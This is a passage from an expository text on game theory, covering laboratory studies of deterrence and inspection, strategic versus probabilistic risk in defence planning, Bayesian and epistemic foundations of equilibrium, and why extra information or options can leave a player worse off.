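Evidence from real crime rates doesn't settle whether penalties deter crime. Tsebelis cited a 1978 review in which the criminologist Daniel Nagin found too little evidence to confirm that they do. That doesn't show that penalties have no effect, and places with a lot of crime may adopt harsher penalties, which would hide a deterrent effect. Rauhut and Junker report that later field studies have conflicting results. In laboratory experiments, the experimenter sets the penalty, so it doesn't depend on how much crime there is.

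### Stealing in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker ran their experiment at the University of Leipzig with 196 people, who made 5,880 decisions in all. They first earned money in a quiz. Half then became potential thieves and half became inspectors, and they kept these roles for 30 rounds. In each round, the computer randomly grouped two potential thieves with two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, in which case the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each inspector watched one of them and could pay 5 points to check for theft, earning 10 if that person had stolen.

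The fine was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for the other 15. One experiment began with the low fine and the other with the high fine, to separate the effect of the fine from the effect of practice. Being a possible victim doesn't change anyone's incentive to steal, so the theory makes the same predictions as for the simple inspection game. The observed figures below are the ranges that contain the middle half of the 15 round-by-round rates:

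| Order of the fines | Fine | Theft predicted | Theft observed | Inspection predicted | Inspection observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Low, then high | 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| High, then low | 6 | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| High, then low | 25 | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

Theft and inspection rates were both lower under the high fine, and the fine affected theft more strongly. This contradicts the claim that penalties have no effect on crime. But inspectors also responded to the fine, though they neither paid nor received it, which supports Tsebelis's point that the chance of an inspection isn't constant. An adviser who assumed it was constant would have correctly predicted that theft would fall, but would have missed the fall in inspections.

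The thieves' behaviour makes sense given what the inspectors did. Under the low fine, stealing breaks even at an inspection rate of 83%. Inspectors checked much less often than that, so stealing was profitable on average. At a rate of 52%, for instance, it earned 5 − 0.52 × 6 = 1.9 points. Under the high fine, the break-even rate is 20%. Inspectors checked more often than that, so stealing lost points on average. At a rate of 36%, it earned 5 − 0.36 × 25 = −4 points. People stole more when stealing was profitable, although many chose the less profitable option under each fine.

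Rauhut and Junker tried to reproduce this pattern with simulated players who estimate their chances from past rounds and respond to those estimates. When these players made no errors, theft and inspection rates swung around the equilibrium, and their averages matched the theory. The simulated players knew nothing about their opponents' payoffs, so players can reach the theoretical result without brilliant reasoning. When random errors made up about half of each decision, the rates came close to those in the laboratory. The fit was worse when errors affected only the players' estimates of their opponents' behaviour.

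They concluded that punishment works because people's rationality is limited. That may be right for this game, but it does not hold in general, because fully rational drivers also respond to the fine in the games with continuous speeds or an announced patrol rate.

### Fines and bonuses at work

*Encouraging Compliance* (2014) tested the single-round version of the repeated inspection game. In the basic game, theory predicts that employees shirk with probability 0.4. Adding a fine for employees caught shirking lowers the predicted probability to 0.2, and adding a bonus for employees found working raises it to 0.7.

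The employer receives the fine and pays the bonus, so both change her payoffs from inspecting. The prediction for fines is therefore consistent with Tsebelis, whose theory implies that a penalty shouldn't affect shirking if it leaves the inspector's payoffs unchanged. Suppose an inspection costs the employer 8 and saves her a wage of 20 if the employee is shirking. She is then indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the employee shirks with probability 8/20 = 0.4. If she also collects a fine of 20, catching a shirker is worth 40 to her, and the probability falls to 8/40 = 0.2. If she instead has to pay a bonus of 20 whenever she inspects and finds the employee working, she is willing to inspect only if the probability of shirking is at least (8 + 20)/(20 + 20) = 0.7.

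In the experiment, fines reduced shirking. Equilibrium theory and the ordinary view that people avoid what costs them money both predict this, so the finding doesn't favour either. The bonus is a better test because the predictions differ. Someone who takes the chance of an inspection as given should shirk less when there is a bonus for working, while the equilibrium predicts much more shirking. The bonus had a far weaker effect than the equilibrium predicts, so the employers' reaction may have offset the bonus's direct appeal to employees, but it didn't outweigh it as the theory predicts.

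Changing the inspector's payoffs, as Tsebelis advises, doesn't reliably reduce crime either. In *How policing incentives affect crime, measurement, and justice*, Adamson and Rentschler (2025) let police officers choose between investigating and patrolling, and civilians between producing and stealing. They varied the severity of an officer's reprimand for punishing an innocent person. Harsher reprimands led to fewer wrongful punishments and higher civilian incomes, but didn't change the amount of crime. When the police have more to decide than whether to inspect, an incentive may change how they work without changing how often stealing is profitable.

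### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

Crime and work bring in feelings about honesty and fairness that might explain why people depart from the theory. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, found a similar departure in an abstract game. One player chooses top or bottom and the other chooses left or right, with payoffs in cents:

| | Left | Right |
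|---|---|---|
| Top | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

This is matching pennies with different numbers, and in equilibrium both players choose each action half the time. Goeree and Holt then changed only the row player's payoff for top and left, from 80 to 320 in one version and to 44 in another. The column player's payoffs stayed the same, so the row player should still have chosen top half the time. The participants played each game once:

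| Row player's payoff at top and left | Top, predicted | Top, observed | Left, predicted | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The theory predicts play almost perfectly in the symmetric game but is badly wrong about the row players in the other two. Nearly all of them chose top when the prize was 320, and almost none did when it was cut to 44.

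Row players would behave this way if they treated the column player as a coin toss. With the prize of 320, top would then be worth 180 on average and bottom 60. With the prize of 44, top would be worth 42 and bottom 60. Treating the column player as a coin toss is the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, since it ignores the column player's reason to avoid left when the prize there is large.

However, the row players' simple reasoning led them to a best response, because some column players still chose left when the prize was large and some still chose right when it was small. With the large prize, column players chose left 16% of the time, so top earned 85 on average and bottom 74, and the 96% of row players who chose top were right to do so. With the small prize, bottom earned 48 on average and top 43.

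Most column players chose right when the large prize made top attractive to the row player, and left when the small prize made bottom attractive. They evidently thought about what the row player wanted, because their own payoffs never changed, and if they had treated the row player as a coin toss, they would have had no reason to prefer either side. The unequal versions undermine the prediction that a player's own payoffs don't affect her choices, but confirm that they affect her opponent's choices. Someone advising the column players would have done badly by treating the row players as a random event with fixed odds, since changing one of the row player's payoffs moved the odds of top from 48% to 96% with the large prize and to 8% with the small one.

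### Storms and attackers

The distinction matters in practice to governments that defend against both natural disasters and terrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism using an event tree, a diagram that divides an attack into stages and assigns a probability to each branch. Engineers use event trees to study accidents in nuclear power plants, where the branches represent events such as a pump failing. In the bioterrorism assessment, many branches represented the terrorists' choices, such as which pathogen to use, and experts supplied the probabilities.

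The US National Research Council criticised this method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). Its committee objected that terrorists are intelligent adversaries who choose actions to achieve their aims and adapt to the defences they meet. The committee recommended that the department not base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the problems.

The error can be large. Suppose an attack with one pathogen would kill 1,000 people and an attack with another would kill 800, and experts think attackers would choose the deadlier one with probability 0.8. The expected number of deaths in an attack is 960. A new vaccine would reduce deaths from the deadlier pathogen to 100. If the probabilities stay the same, expected deaths fall to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 800 = 240, so the vaccine appears to save 720 lives. But attackers who learn of the vaccine and want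 to kill as many people as possible will use the other pathogen and kill 800, so the vaccine saves only 160. The experts' probabilities could be accurate for a world without the vaccine and still mislead a government deciding whether to buy it.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice – terrorists do not*, compared the best defences against what they call probabilistic and strategic risks. In their model, a defender divides a limited budget among several sites, and each unit spent at a site reduces the possible damage there by a fixed amount. Against a probabilistic risk, the defender should concentrate the budget where it reduces expected damage most. Against a strategic risk, she should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site, because an attacker will strike there.

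Suppose there are two sites and a budget of 10 units. Damage at the harbour would be 100, less 4 for each unit spent there. Damage at the airport would be 80, less 6 for each unit spent there. A storm is equally likely to hit either site, while an attacker sees the defences and strikes where the damage will be greatest:

| Units spent at the harbour and the airport | Damage at the harbour | Damage at the airport | Expected damage from the storm | Damage from the attacker |
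|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 100 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| 8 and 2 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |

Spending the whole budget at the airport is best against the storm, because each unit spent there reduces expected damage by 3, compared with 2 at the harbour. It is a poor choice against the attacker, who will strike the harbour instead. Splitting the budget 8 to 2 between the airport and the harbour limits the damage to 68 whichever site he attacks, and no other split guarantees a lower figure. The defender can guarantee this result without estimating any probabilities, just as the kicker could guarantee his chance of scoring.

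This advice suits an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible. If he cares more about one site for symbolic reasons, the game is no longer zero-sum, and the defender might do better to put more of her budget there. She then needs to know something about his aims, and may have to express her uncertainty about them as probabilities. An event tree can include this if the analyst re-estimates the attacker's choices for each defence being considered.

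## Can a player form beliefs about the others and maximise as before?

A driver makes no mistake if she estimates her chance of meeting a patrol and maximises her expected payoff, as long as she revises the estimate when the police have a reason to change their habits. Any player can do the same. If being rational means only this, every player has an optimal strategy after all, and a game is just a decision under uncertainty.

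### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argued that a player should maximise her expected payoff given her own probabilities for the others' moves, and that no standard of rationality determines what those probabilities should be. In their view, whether an opponent is rational, or thinks the player is rational, is a question of fact, and the player should use whatever evidence she has about it. Players who follow this advice may not reach an equilibrium, and Kadane and Larkey saw nothing wrong with that.

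In the penalty kick, a kicker who shoots left with probability 0.6 scores with probability 0.48 whatever the keeper does. Suppose he has watched this keeper and expects a dive to the left with probability 0.8. Shooting left then scores with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52, and shooting right with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. On the Bayesian view, which applies personal probabilities to everything uncertain, he should shoot left rather than randomise.

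This calculation is the same whether or not the game is zero-sum and however many players it has. Kadane and Larkey concluded that these distinctions, though central to game theory, seem unimportant once players have probabilities for what the others will do. Whether people play once or many times matters more, since past play is evidence. They also accused game theorists of confusing how a player should choose with how people do choose. Maximising expected payoff answers the first question, but a player needs psychology and other empirical work to estimate what people do.

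Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that this ignores the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. Equilibrium and similar concepts are attempts to work out what follows from that information. He added that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect each other to be completely rational.

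The kicker's estimate is open to this objection. A rational keeper dives left only if he thinks the chance of a shot to the left is at most 0.6. A kicker who is certain to shoot left is therefore relying on the keeper not to expect it, and he ought to ask why a keeper who can do the same calculations wouldn't expect it. Kadane and Larkey could agree, but they would have him look for the answer in the keeper's record.

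Kadane and Larkey published a reply in the same issue of *Management Science*, and Harsanyi added a rejoinder. They disagree about how much follows from the players' expecting each other to be rational. If these mutual expectations were enough to fix the probabilities, Kadane and Larkey's player would have no freedom in choosing them.

### How far rationality restricts beliefs

Two economists worked this out independently in papers published in the same issue of *Econometrica*, Bernheim's (1984) *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* and Pearce's (1984) *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*. Like Kadane and Larkey, Bernheim begins with players who are uncertain about each other's choices and obey Savage's axioms. He then assumes that this is common knowledge, meaning that all the players know it, all know that all know it, and so on without end.

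Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, define the strategies that are consistent with this assumption. A strategy is justifiable if it is optimal for some belief about what the opponent will do. It is rationalizable if it is optimal for a belief that gives positive probability only to the opponent's justifiable strategies, which must in turn be optimal for beliefs of the same kind, and so on.

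Bernheim's example has two players, A and B, with four strategies each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 | 0, 1 |
| A2 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 0, 1 |
| A3 | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 | 0, 1 |
| A4 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 | 10, −1 |

B should never choose B4. If B tossed a coin between B1 and B3, the expected payoff would be 3.5, 2, 3.5 or 0, depending on A's choice, while B4 would earn 1, 1, 1 or −1. So whatever B believes about A's choice, at least one of B1 and B3 has a higher expected payoff than B4.

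A4 can earn 10, but only if B chooses B4. If A knows that B is rational, A assigns B4 zero probability. A4 then earns nothing, while A2 earns at least 3. A can therefore rule out A4 too, although doing so requires an assumption about B.

The process stops there. A2 and B2 are best responses to each other and form the only equilibrium. But A can also rationally choose A1 if A expects B3. B would choose B3 if B expected A3, A would choose A3 if A expected B1, and B would choose B1 if B expected A1, which completes the loop. A can repeat this chain for any number of levels of "A thinks that B thinks" without assuming an irrational choice by either player. All four strategies in the chain are therefore rationalizable. Bernheim points out that if both players use only these strategies and are equally good at guessing, each averages 3.5, compared with 3 in equilibrium.

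How much this process removes depends on the game. In the market with two growers, it leaves only 4 crates each, but in the film game and the penalty kick it removes nothing. The kicker can expect a dive to the left because he thinks the keeper expects a shot to the right, and he can explain that expectation with a chain like A's.

So Harsanyi was right that mutual rationality is information, and a player who ignored it might waste time preparing for B4. But as Kadane and Larkey said, in many games it places almost no limits on the probabilities. Bernheim imagines a reader playing against him and wondering whether he will make the conventional choice or try to outguess someone who does. He writes that the answer is a matter of "psychology, not rationality".

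### Aumann's common prior

In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) tried to derive an equilibrium from the Bayesian view. He agreed with Kadane and Larkey that players should assign probabilities to each other's choices, but thought they had ignored that a rational player must consider how the others reason about her. His result concerns correlated equilibrium, a concept he introduced in 1974.

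He illustrates the concept with a version of Chicken:

| | Swerve | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Continue | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a referee picks one of the three cells without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver his own action. A driver who hears "continue" knows that the other heard "swerve", so he earns 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A driver who hears "swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard either word. Obeying would earn him 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 on average, and disobeying would earn him 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.5. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and each averages 5.

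A correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions in which no player gains by departing from their recommended action if the others follow theirs. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium whose recommendations are independent of each other. But no Nash equilibrium of this game gives the drivers their payoffs of 5 each. The Nash equilibria give them 2 and 7, 7 and 2, or 4⅔ each, and even choosing among these by lot cannot give the two drivers a total of 10.

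Aumann's 1987 paper does away with the referee. It describes a set of possible states of the world, each of which specifies everything the players might be uncertain about, including what every player does. Each player has some information about the true state and chooses the best action given that information. The argument then takes three short steps:

1. Various pieces of information might lead a player to the same action, say swerving. Swerving is best for him given each of them, so it is also best on average over all of them.
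2. He therefore has no reason to deviate if all he knows is that he is going to swerve, which is just what the referee would have told him.
3. If all the players started from the same probabilities for the states, a single distribution over joint actions satisfies this condition for everyone, so it is a correlated equilibrium.

Nobody randomises in this account. In matching pennies, each player knows which side she will show, and the probability of 1/2 describes only her opponent's belief about which side that will be.

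The last step depends on the common prior assumption, under which any difference between people's probabilities comes from a difference in their information. Aumann acknowledges that this is the one part of his model that doesn't follow from the Bayesian approach. Without it very little follows, as he shows with a zero-sum game. The table gives the row player's payoffs:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
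|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Top guarantees the row player 1, and left prevents him from getting more, so top and left are the minimax strategies. Suppose instead that the row player chooses between middle and bottom, and the column player between middle and right. Whichever he chooses, the row player thinks he has a two-thirds chance of winning 9 and a one-third chance of losing 9. The column player thinks the same about herself. Each expects to gain 3 on average, more than the 2 each would expect from switching to top or left. Both are maximising, and each may know exactly what the other believes, but they can't both gain in a zero-sum game.

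Aumann defends the common prior by contrasting probabilities with tastes. People ask experts for probabilities and criticise each other for wishful thinking, but it would be silly to ask an expert what one's tastes ought to be. He sees no rational basis for people to disagree if they have always had exactly the same information. Nau (1992), in *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information*, adds an argument based on betting. In the zero-sum game above, an outsider could sell the row player, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if he wins, and sell the column player a similar ticket on her winning. Both would think the price a bargain, and the outsider would collect $1.20 and pay out $1. Nau shows that a common prior can be reconciled with personal probabilities if players reveal their beliefs by accepting gambles and leave no room for such certain profits. Their choices then need not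 be independent, as they are in a Nash equilibrium. This is a good reason for agreement among people who can bet with each other or with a third party, but a kicker and a keeper usually can't.

The philosopher Isaac Levi objected to a different part of the argument. Aumann's states specify every player's action, so the prior gives each player a probability for her own choice. Levi held that a player who is still deciding can't have one. If she is sure that she will choose rationally, any option she recognises as inferior has zero probability and is no longer open to her, so the rule that she should maximise excludes nothing. Without probabilities for her own actions, she has no prior over joint actions to share with anyone. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, also notes that Savage's states leave out the decision maker's own choice, while Aumann's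 include it.

Aumann had anticipated this worry. His model takes the viewpoint of an outside observer who doesn't know what any of the players will do, and he says that a player conditions on the information that leads to her choice rather than on the choice itself. This makes the mathematics consistent, but if the prior belongs to an observer, the theorem needs a reason why the players' own beliefs should agree with it. Hédoin argues that Aumann's defence is purely formal and that it is hard to say what the assumption means in substance. Aumann did show that Bayesian players can be in equilibrium without knowing each other's strategies, but his proof that they must be in equilibrium assumes that they also share a prior.

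### What players must know to be in a Nash equilibrium

Correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) asked what players must know for their beliefs to satisfy the Nash condition. If each player is rational and knows what the others will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium by definition. The more interesting case is a player who knows only what the others believe.

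If two players each know both players' payoffs, that both are rational, and what both believe about each other's choice, their beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. In the film game, suppose the wife thinks there is an even chance that her husband will go to *Lethal Weapon*, and he knows this. At those odds she should go there herself. If he knows her payoffs and that she is rational, he is sure she will. But if she knows he is sure, she knows he will go there too, so she can't still think the chances are even. Only beliefs that match one of the game's three equilibria are consistent with this reasoning.

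Equilibrium between two players doesn't require common knowledge, although many game theorists, including Aumann and Brandenburger themselves, had written that it does. Each player needs to know these things, but doesn't need to know that the other knows them.

With three or more players, the conditions are much more demanding. The players need a common prior, and their beliefs about each other's actions must be common knowledge. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while Matt chooses between a certain 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the pennies match. Everyone thinks each penny is equally likely to show either side. But Matt also thinks the pennies will match with probability 3/4, so he values the bet at 2.25 and takes it. In the only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin choose independently, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the certain 2. Payoffs,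 rationality and beliefs are all common knowledge in this example, but the players are out of equilibrium because they don't share a prior.

Requiring even two players to know each other's beliefs is demanding. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the statistics on which the salesman bases his expectations of customers, though they don't want to make too much of it. Their conditions for equilibrium are sufficient but not necessary, since players may reach one by accident without knowing anything. But a player can't assume that reasoning alone will lead her to an equilibrium.

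### Where the probabilities come from

Two notes in *Management Science* returned to the original dispute. Roth and Schoumaker (1983), in *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, reconsidered it in light of experiments. Rothkopf (1983), in *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, focused mainly on bidding and proposed models of competitors who are influenced partly by rational analysis and partly by other things.

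*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reports an experiment in which two people bargain over 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gives its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, which is $40 for one player and $10 for the other. Both players state how many tickets they want. If the demands total more than 100, each player either repeats their demand or accepts what the other has offered. If both repeat, neither gets anything.

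Harsanyi had a theory of what rational players should believe in such a game. Suppose the $40 player demands 50 tickets and the $10 player demands 80. The $40 player gets 20 for certain if he accepts, and 50 if he repeats his demand and the other gives in. He should repeat it if he thinks the chance that the other will also repeat is below 0.6. The $10 player can have 50 for certain or hope for 80, so his limit is 0.375. Harsanyi assumed that rational players expect the one with the lower limit to give in, here the $10 player, so they split the tickets equally. The players' beliefs then follow from the game, and the size of the prizes is irrelevant.

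Roth and Schoumaker tried to change the beliefs without changing the game. Thirty students played 25 rounds each. In two of the three groups, their opponent in the first 15 rounds was a computer, though they thought it was a person. For one group, the computer pushed towards giving the $40 player 20 tickets and the $10 player 80, which is worth $8 to each on average. For another, it pushed towards an equal split. A control group played against each other throughout. In the last ten rounds everyone played against people from their own group, and could see how each opponent had fared in rounds 11 to 15:

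| Group | $40 player's average share | $10 player's average share | Rounds without agreement, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained towards 20–80 | 27.3 | 69.5 | 9 |
| Control | 43.2 | 55.7 | 15 |
| Trained towards 50–50 | 49.7 | 50.2 | 9 |

The shares are averages over the rounds that ended in agreement. The groups were small, but the differences between them were large and showed no sign of fading over the ten rounds. People who expected opponents to insist on a certain split kept meeting opponents who did. A newcomer who knew all the rules and payoffs would still have needed to know which group she was joining.

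Bargaining can have many equilibria, so experience unsurprisingly matters. The traveller's dilemma is a harder test for the Bayesian view because rationality and common knowledge leave only one strategy. In this game, an airline has lost two travellers' identical belongings. Each traveller claims a whole number of cents between 180 and 300. The airline pays both the lower claim, then transfers a fixed sum from the traveller who claimed more to the one who claimed less.

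With a transfer of 5, no belief about the other traveller's claim makes 300 the best claim. If he might claim 299 or 300, claiming 299 earns more. If he is sure to claim less than 299, matching the highest claim he might make earns more. Once both travellers rule out 300, the same argument rules out 299, then 298, and so on until only 180 is left. The conclusion is the same with a transfer of 180.

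Goeree and Holt tested both versions of the game. With a transfer of 180, close to 80% of people claimed 180, as the theory predicts. With a transfer of 5, the average claim was 280.

A traveller who believed the theory would have done badly when the transfer was small. Against a claim of 300, claiming 180 earns 185, while claiming 299 earns 304. This does not depend on meeting someone who claims the maximum. If claims average 280 and none exceeds 300, more than 60% of them must be 250 or higher. A claim of 250 therefore earns at least 0.6 × 250 + 0.4 × 175 = 220 on average, while a claim of 180 never earns more than 185.

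Harsanyi's theory was about players who expect each other to be rational, so the result doesn't refute it. It does show that this expectation can be false, and that relying on it can lose a player money. When the transfer is small, very little doubt is enough to upset the argument for claiming 180. Suppose a traveller thinks the other will claim either 300 or 180. With a transfer of 5, claiming 299 is better than claiming 180 if the chance of 300 is above 4%. With a transfer of 180, that chance has to be above 60%. Equilibrium theory prescribes 180 in both versions and doesn't indicate that it will fail in one of them.

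Kadane and Larkey's traveller would do well in both if she knew how people behave, but she may never have seen the game before. One way to estimate their behaviour is to use level-k models, which economists developed in the 1990s to explain experiments. In these models, people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the game, a level-1 player chooses a best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. Researchers estimate from experiments how many people are at each level, and usually find most of them at the lower levels.

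If a level-0 traveller is equally likely to make any claim, a level-1 traveller claims 290 when the transfer is 5, and a level-2 traveller claims 289. When the transfer is 180, the level-1 traveller already claims 180. This matches the contrast that Goeree and Holt found, although the level-1 traveller only treats the other as a random event. The model's accuracy depends on its assumptions about level 0 and the number of people at each level, which may not carry over from one game or group of people to another. Modelling Roth and Schoumaker's students would have required a different level 0 for each group.

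### What the Bayesian view leaves in place

A player with definite beliefs about the others has an optimal strategy, as Kadane and Larkey rightly insisted. But which strategy is optimal depends on her beliefs, which the game doesn't specify and rationality often doesn't determine.

Suppose the wife and the husband in the film game each give the other an even chance of going to *Lethal Weapon*. At those odds she should go there and he should go to *Wondrous Love*. Both know all the payoffs, both maximise correctly, and each sits alone. Their estimates were poor, but so might be a machine owner's estimate of the breakdown rate. The owner can correct hers from past records, but the wife, like the growers, can't rely on records once her husband expects her to act on them. (Learning from repeated play therefore raises difficulties of its own.)

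Advice based on beliefs about the other players can also stop being the best choice if everyone follows it. A consultant who knows that travellers claim about 280 cents can tell a client to claim 279, which earns 284 against a claim of 280. If the airline's magazine prints the same advice and everyone follows it, each traveller gets 279 and the best claim becomes 278. Only the advice to claim 180 would still be best if everyone followed it, but a traveller who took it while the others were still claiming 280 would earn about a dollar less than by claiming 279.

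## Why can more information or more options leave a player worse off?

Extra information or options never lower the best expected payoff a lone decision maker can attain. In a game, either can leave a player worse off, because the other players respond to what they think she knows and can do.

### Why a lone decision maker can't lose

When no other players are involved, an extra option can't leave a person worse off, because adding a payoff to a list can't lower the highest payoff on it. A walker who has an umbrella and gets a raincoat too can leave the raincoat at home and do as well as before.

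Information works the same way, because she can ignore it. In the umbrella problem, where the chance of rain is 0.6, the best the walker can expect without a forecast is 5, from taking the umbrella. With a perfect forecast, she can leave it at home in dry weather and get 10, so she expects 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. In general, if z stands for what an observation might reveal, her best expected payoffs are:

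- with the observation, Σ P(z) × max over acts of E[payoff(act) | z];
- without it, max over acts of Σ P(z) × E[payoff(act) | z].

If she observes z before acting, she can choose the best act for each z instead of one act for all of them. She can still choose the same act every time, so her expected payoff is never lower than it would be without the observation. The statistician I. J. Good published this argument in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

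A less reliable forecast helps less. If the forecast is wrong one time in five, the walker's expected payoff is 6, which is more than 5 but less than 7. David Blackwell showed that one observation is at least as useful as another in every decision problem exactly when adding noise to the first could produce the second. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended the result to observations with infinitely many possible outcomes.

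These proofs assume that observing doesn't itself lower the player's payoff or change the probabilities of the states. Reading a forecast doesn't change the weather, but a rival who knows that someone is watching him may act differently.

### A follower who sees too much

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with two competing manufacturers. Suppose production is free and the price is 120 minus the firms' total output. This is the two growers' market with larger numbers. If both firms choose their output at the same time, each produces 40, the price is 40, and each earns 1,600.

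Now suppose the first firm chooses an output x that it can't change, and the second firm sees x before choosing its own output. The second firm's best response is (120 − x)/2, which makes the price (120 − x)/2 as well. The first firm can therefore predict that it will earn x(120 − x)/2. This is largest at x = 60, where the first firm earns 1,800. The second firm produces 30 and earns 900.

The second firm has the same costs and customers as before, and it earns 700 less only because it knows more. It might try to avoid this loss by announcing that it will produce 40 whatever the first firm produces. If the first firm believed this, it would produce 40 too. But once the first firm has produced 60, the second would earn only 800 by carrying out the threat and 900 by giving way, so the first firm has no reason to believe it.

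Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to comparing two different games in this way. In the example, the second firm gains the ability to see, but the first firm also learns of this. Neyman argues that both situations should be part of one larger game, and proves that if only one player's information then improves, that player is never worse off in equilibrium.

To separate the two changes, suppose the first firm thinks there is an even chance that the second can see its output. Only the second firm knows whether it can. An extra unit from the first firm then reduces the second firm's output by a quarter of a unit on average, instead of half a unit or nothing:

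| What the first firm believes | First firm's output | Second firm's output | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second firm can't see | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| There is an even chance that it can | 48 | 36 | 1,728 | 1,296 |
| The second firm can see | 60 | 30 | 1,800 | 900 |

In the middle row, the second firm earns 1,296 whether it can see or not, so its loss of 304 comes from the first firm's suspicion. Neyman is therefore right that the information itself does no harm, but a firm that can't hide its new source of information still has good reason not to acquire it.

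Because other players react to it, information can raise or lower any player's payoff. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, give examples in which information helps everyone, only the player who receives it, only the other player, or nobody. The sale of a used car shows how information can leave both sides worse off. The car is equally likely to be good or bad. A good car is worth 100 to the seller and 120 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth 20 and 40. If neither knows which it is, the car is worth on average 60 to the seller and 80 to the buyer, so they can trade at 70 and each expect to gain 10.

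If the buyer knows that the seller has had the car inspected, that deal falls through. The seller would keep a good car rather than accept 70, so an offer of 70 would buy only a bad one. An offer of 100 or more would buy the car whether it was good or bad, but the car is worth only 80 to the buyer on average. They therefore trade only when the car is bad, at a price of, say, 30. Each then gains 10 half the time, or 5 on average. The seller would be better off if she could prove that she had not had the car inspected.

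Bassan and colleagues make a qualified exception for zero-sum games. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's equilibrium payoff equals her security level, the most she can guarantee herself, and having more strategies can't lower it. For example, if the penalty kicker could see which way the keeper was diving, the keeper would do best to always dive left, and the kicker's chance of scoring would rise from 0.48 to 0.6.

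In other games, whether information helps a player can depend on how much of it they get. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) analyses games in which a player can pay for a chance of learning the opponent's move. In one of them, small amounts of information help the buyer, but when information becomes cheap enough, the opponent switches to a safe strategy to avoid exploitation, and the buyer's payoff falls. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost every game, some small change in the terms would give a player more information and a lower expected payoff, unless one restricts which changes to consider. Their result does not show that most changes are harmful.

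### Gaining by giving up options

Harmful information and harmful options are closely related, because information gives a player more strategies. A firm that can see its rival's output can choose a fixed output, as any firm can, but it can also follow rules such as "produce half of what the market has left". Gossner (2010) proves the converse in *Ability and knowledge*, showing that whenever some players have more strategies in one game than in another, the difference can be represented as a difference in what they know.

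The first firm's position shows how an extra option can hurt. Its output of 60 is not a best response to the second firm's 30, since producing 45 would earn it 2,025 instead of 1,800. But if it could still cut its output after the second firm had chosen, the second firm would not expect it to stay at 60. Both would end up producing 40, and the first firm would earn 200 less than it does without the option to revise.

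Commitment means fixing one's strategy, visibly and irrevocably, before the others choose. The economist Thomas Schelling made it central to bargaining theory in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), arguing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, though not the book itself.

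In Schelling's main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay only $16,000. The seller knows this, so she has no reason to believe him when he says $16,000 is his limit. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than not sell, she gives in, and the buyer has gained by making some of his own options worse.

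Schelling discusses several weaknesses of this tactic. The seller has to know about the bet, or the buyer gives up his flexibility without gaining anything. She could also offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. And she might commit herself to $19,000 at the same moment. If the two are bargaining by letter and their commitments cross in the post, there is no sale. A player who can't receive messages can then have an advantage, because the other side's message can't deter them.

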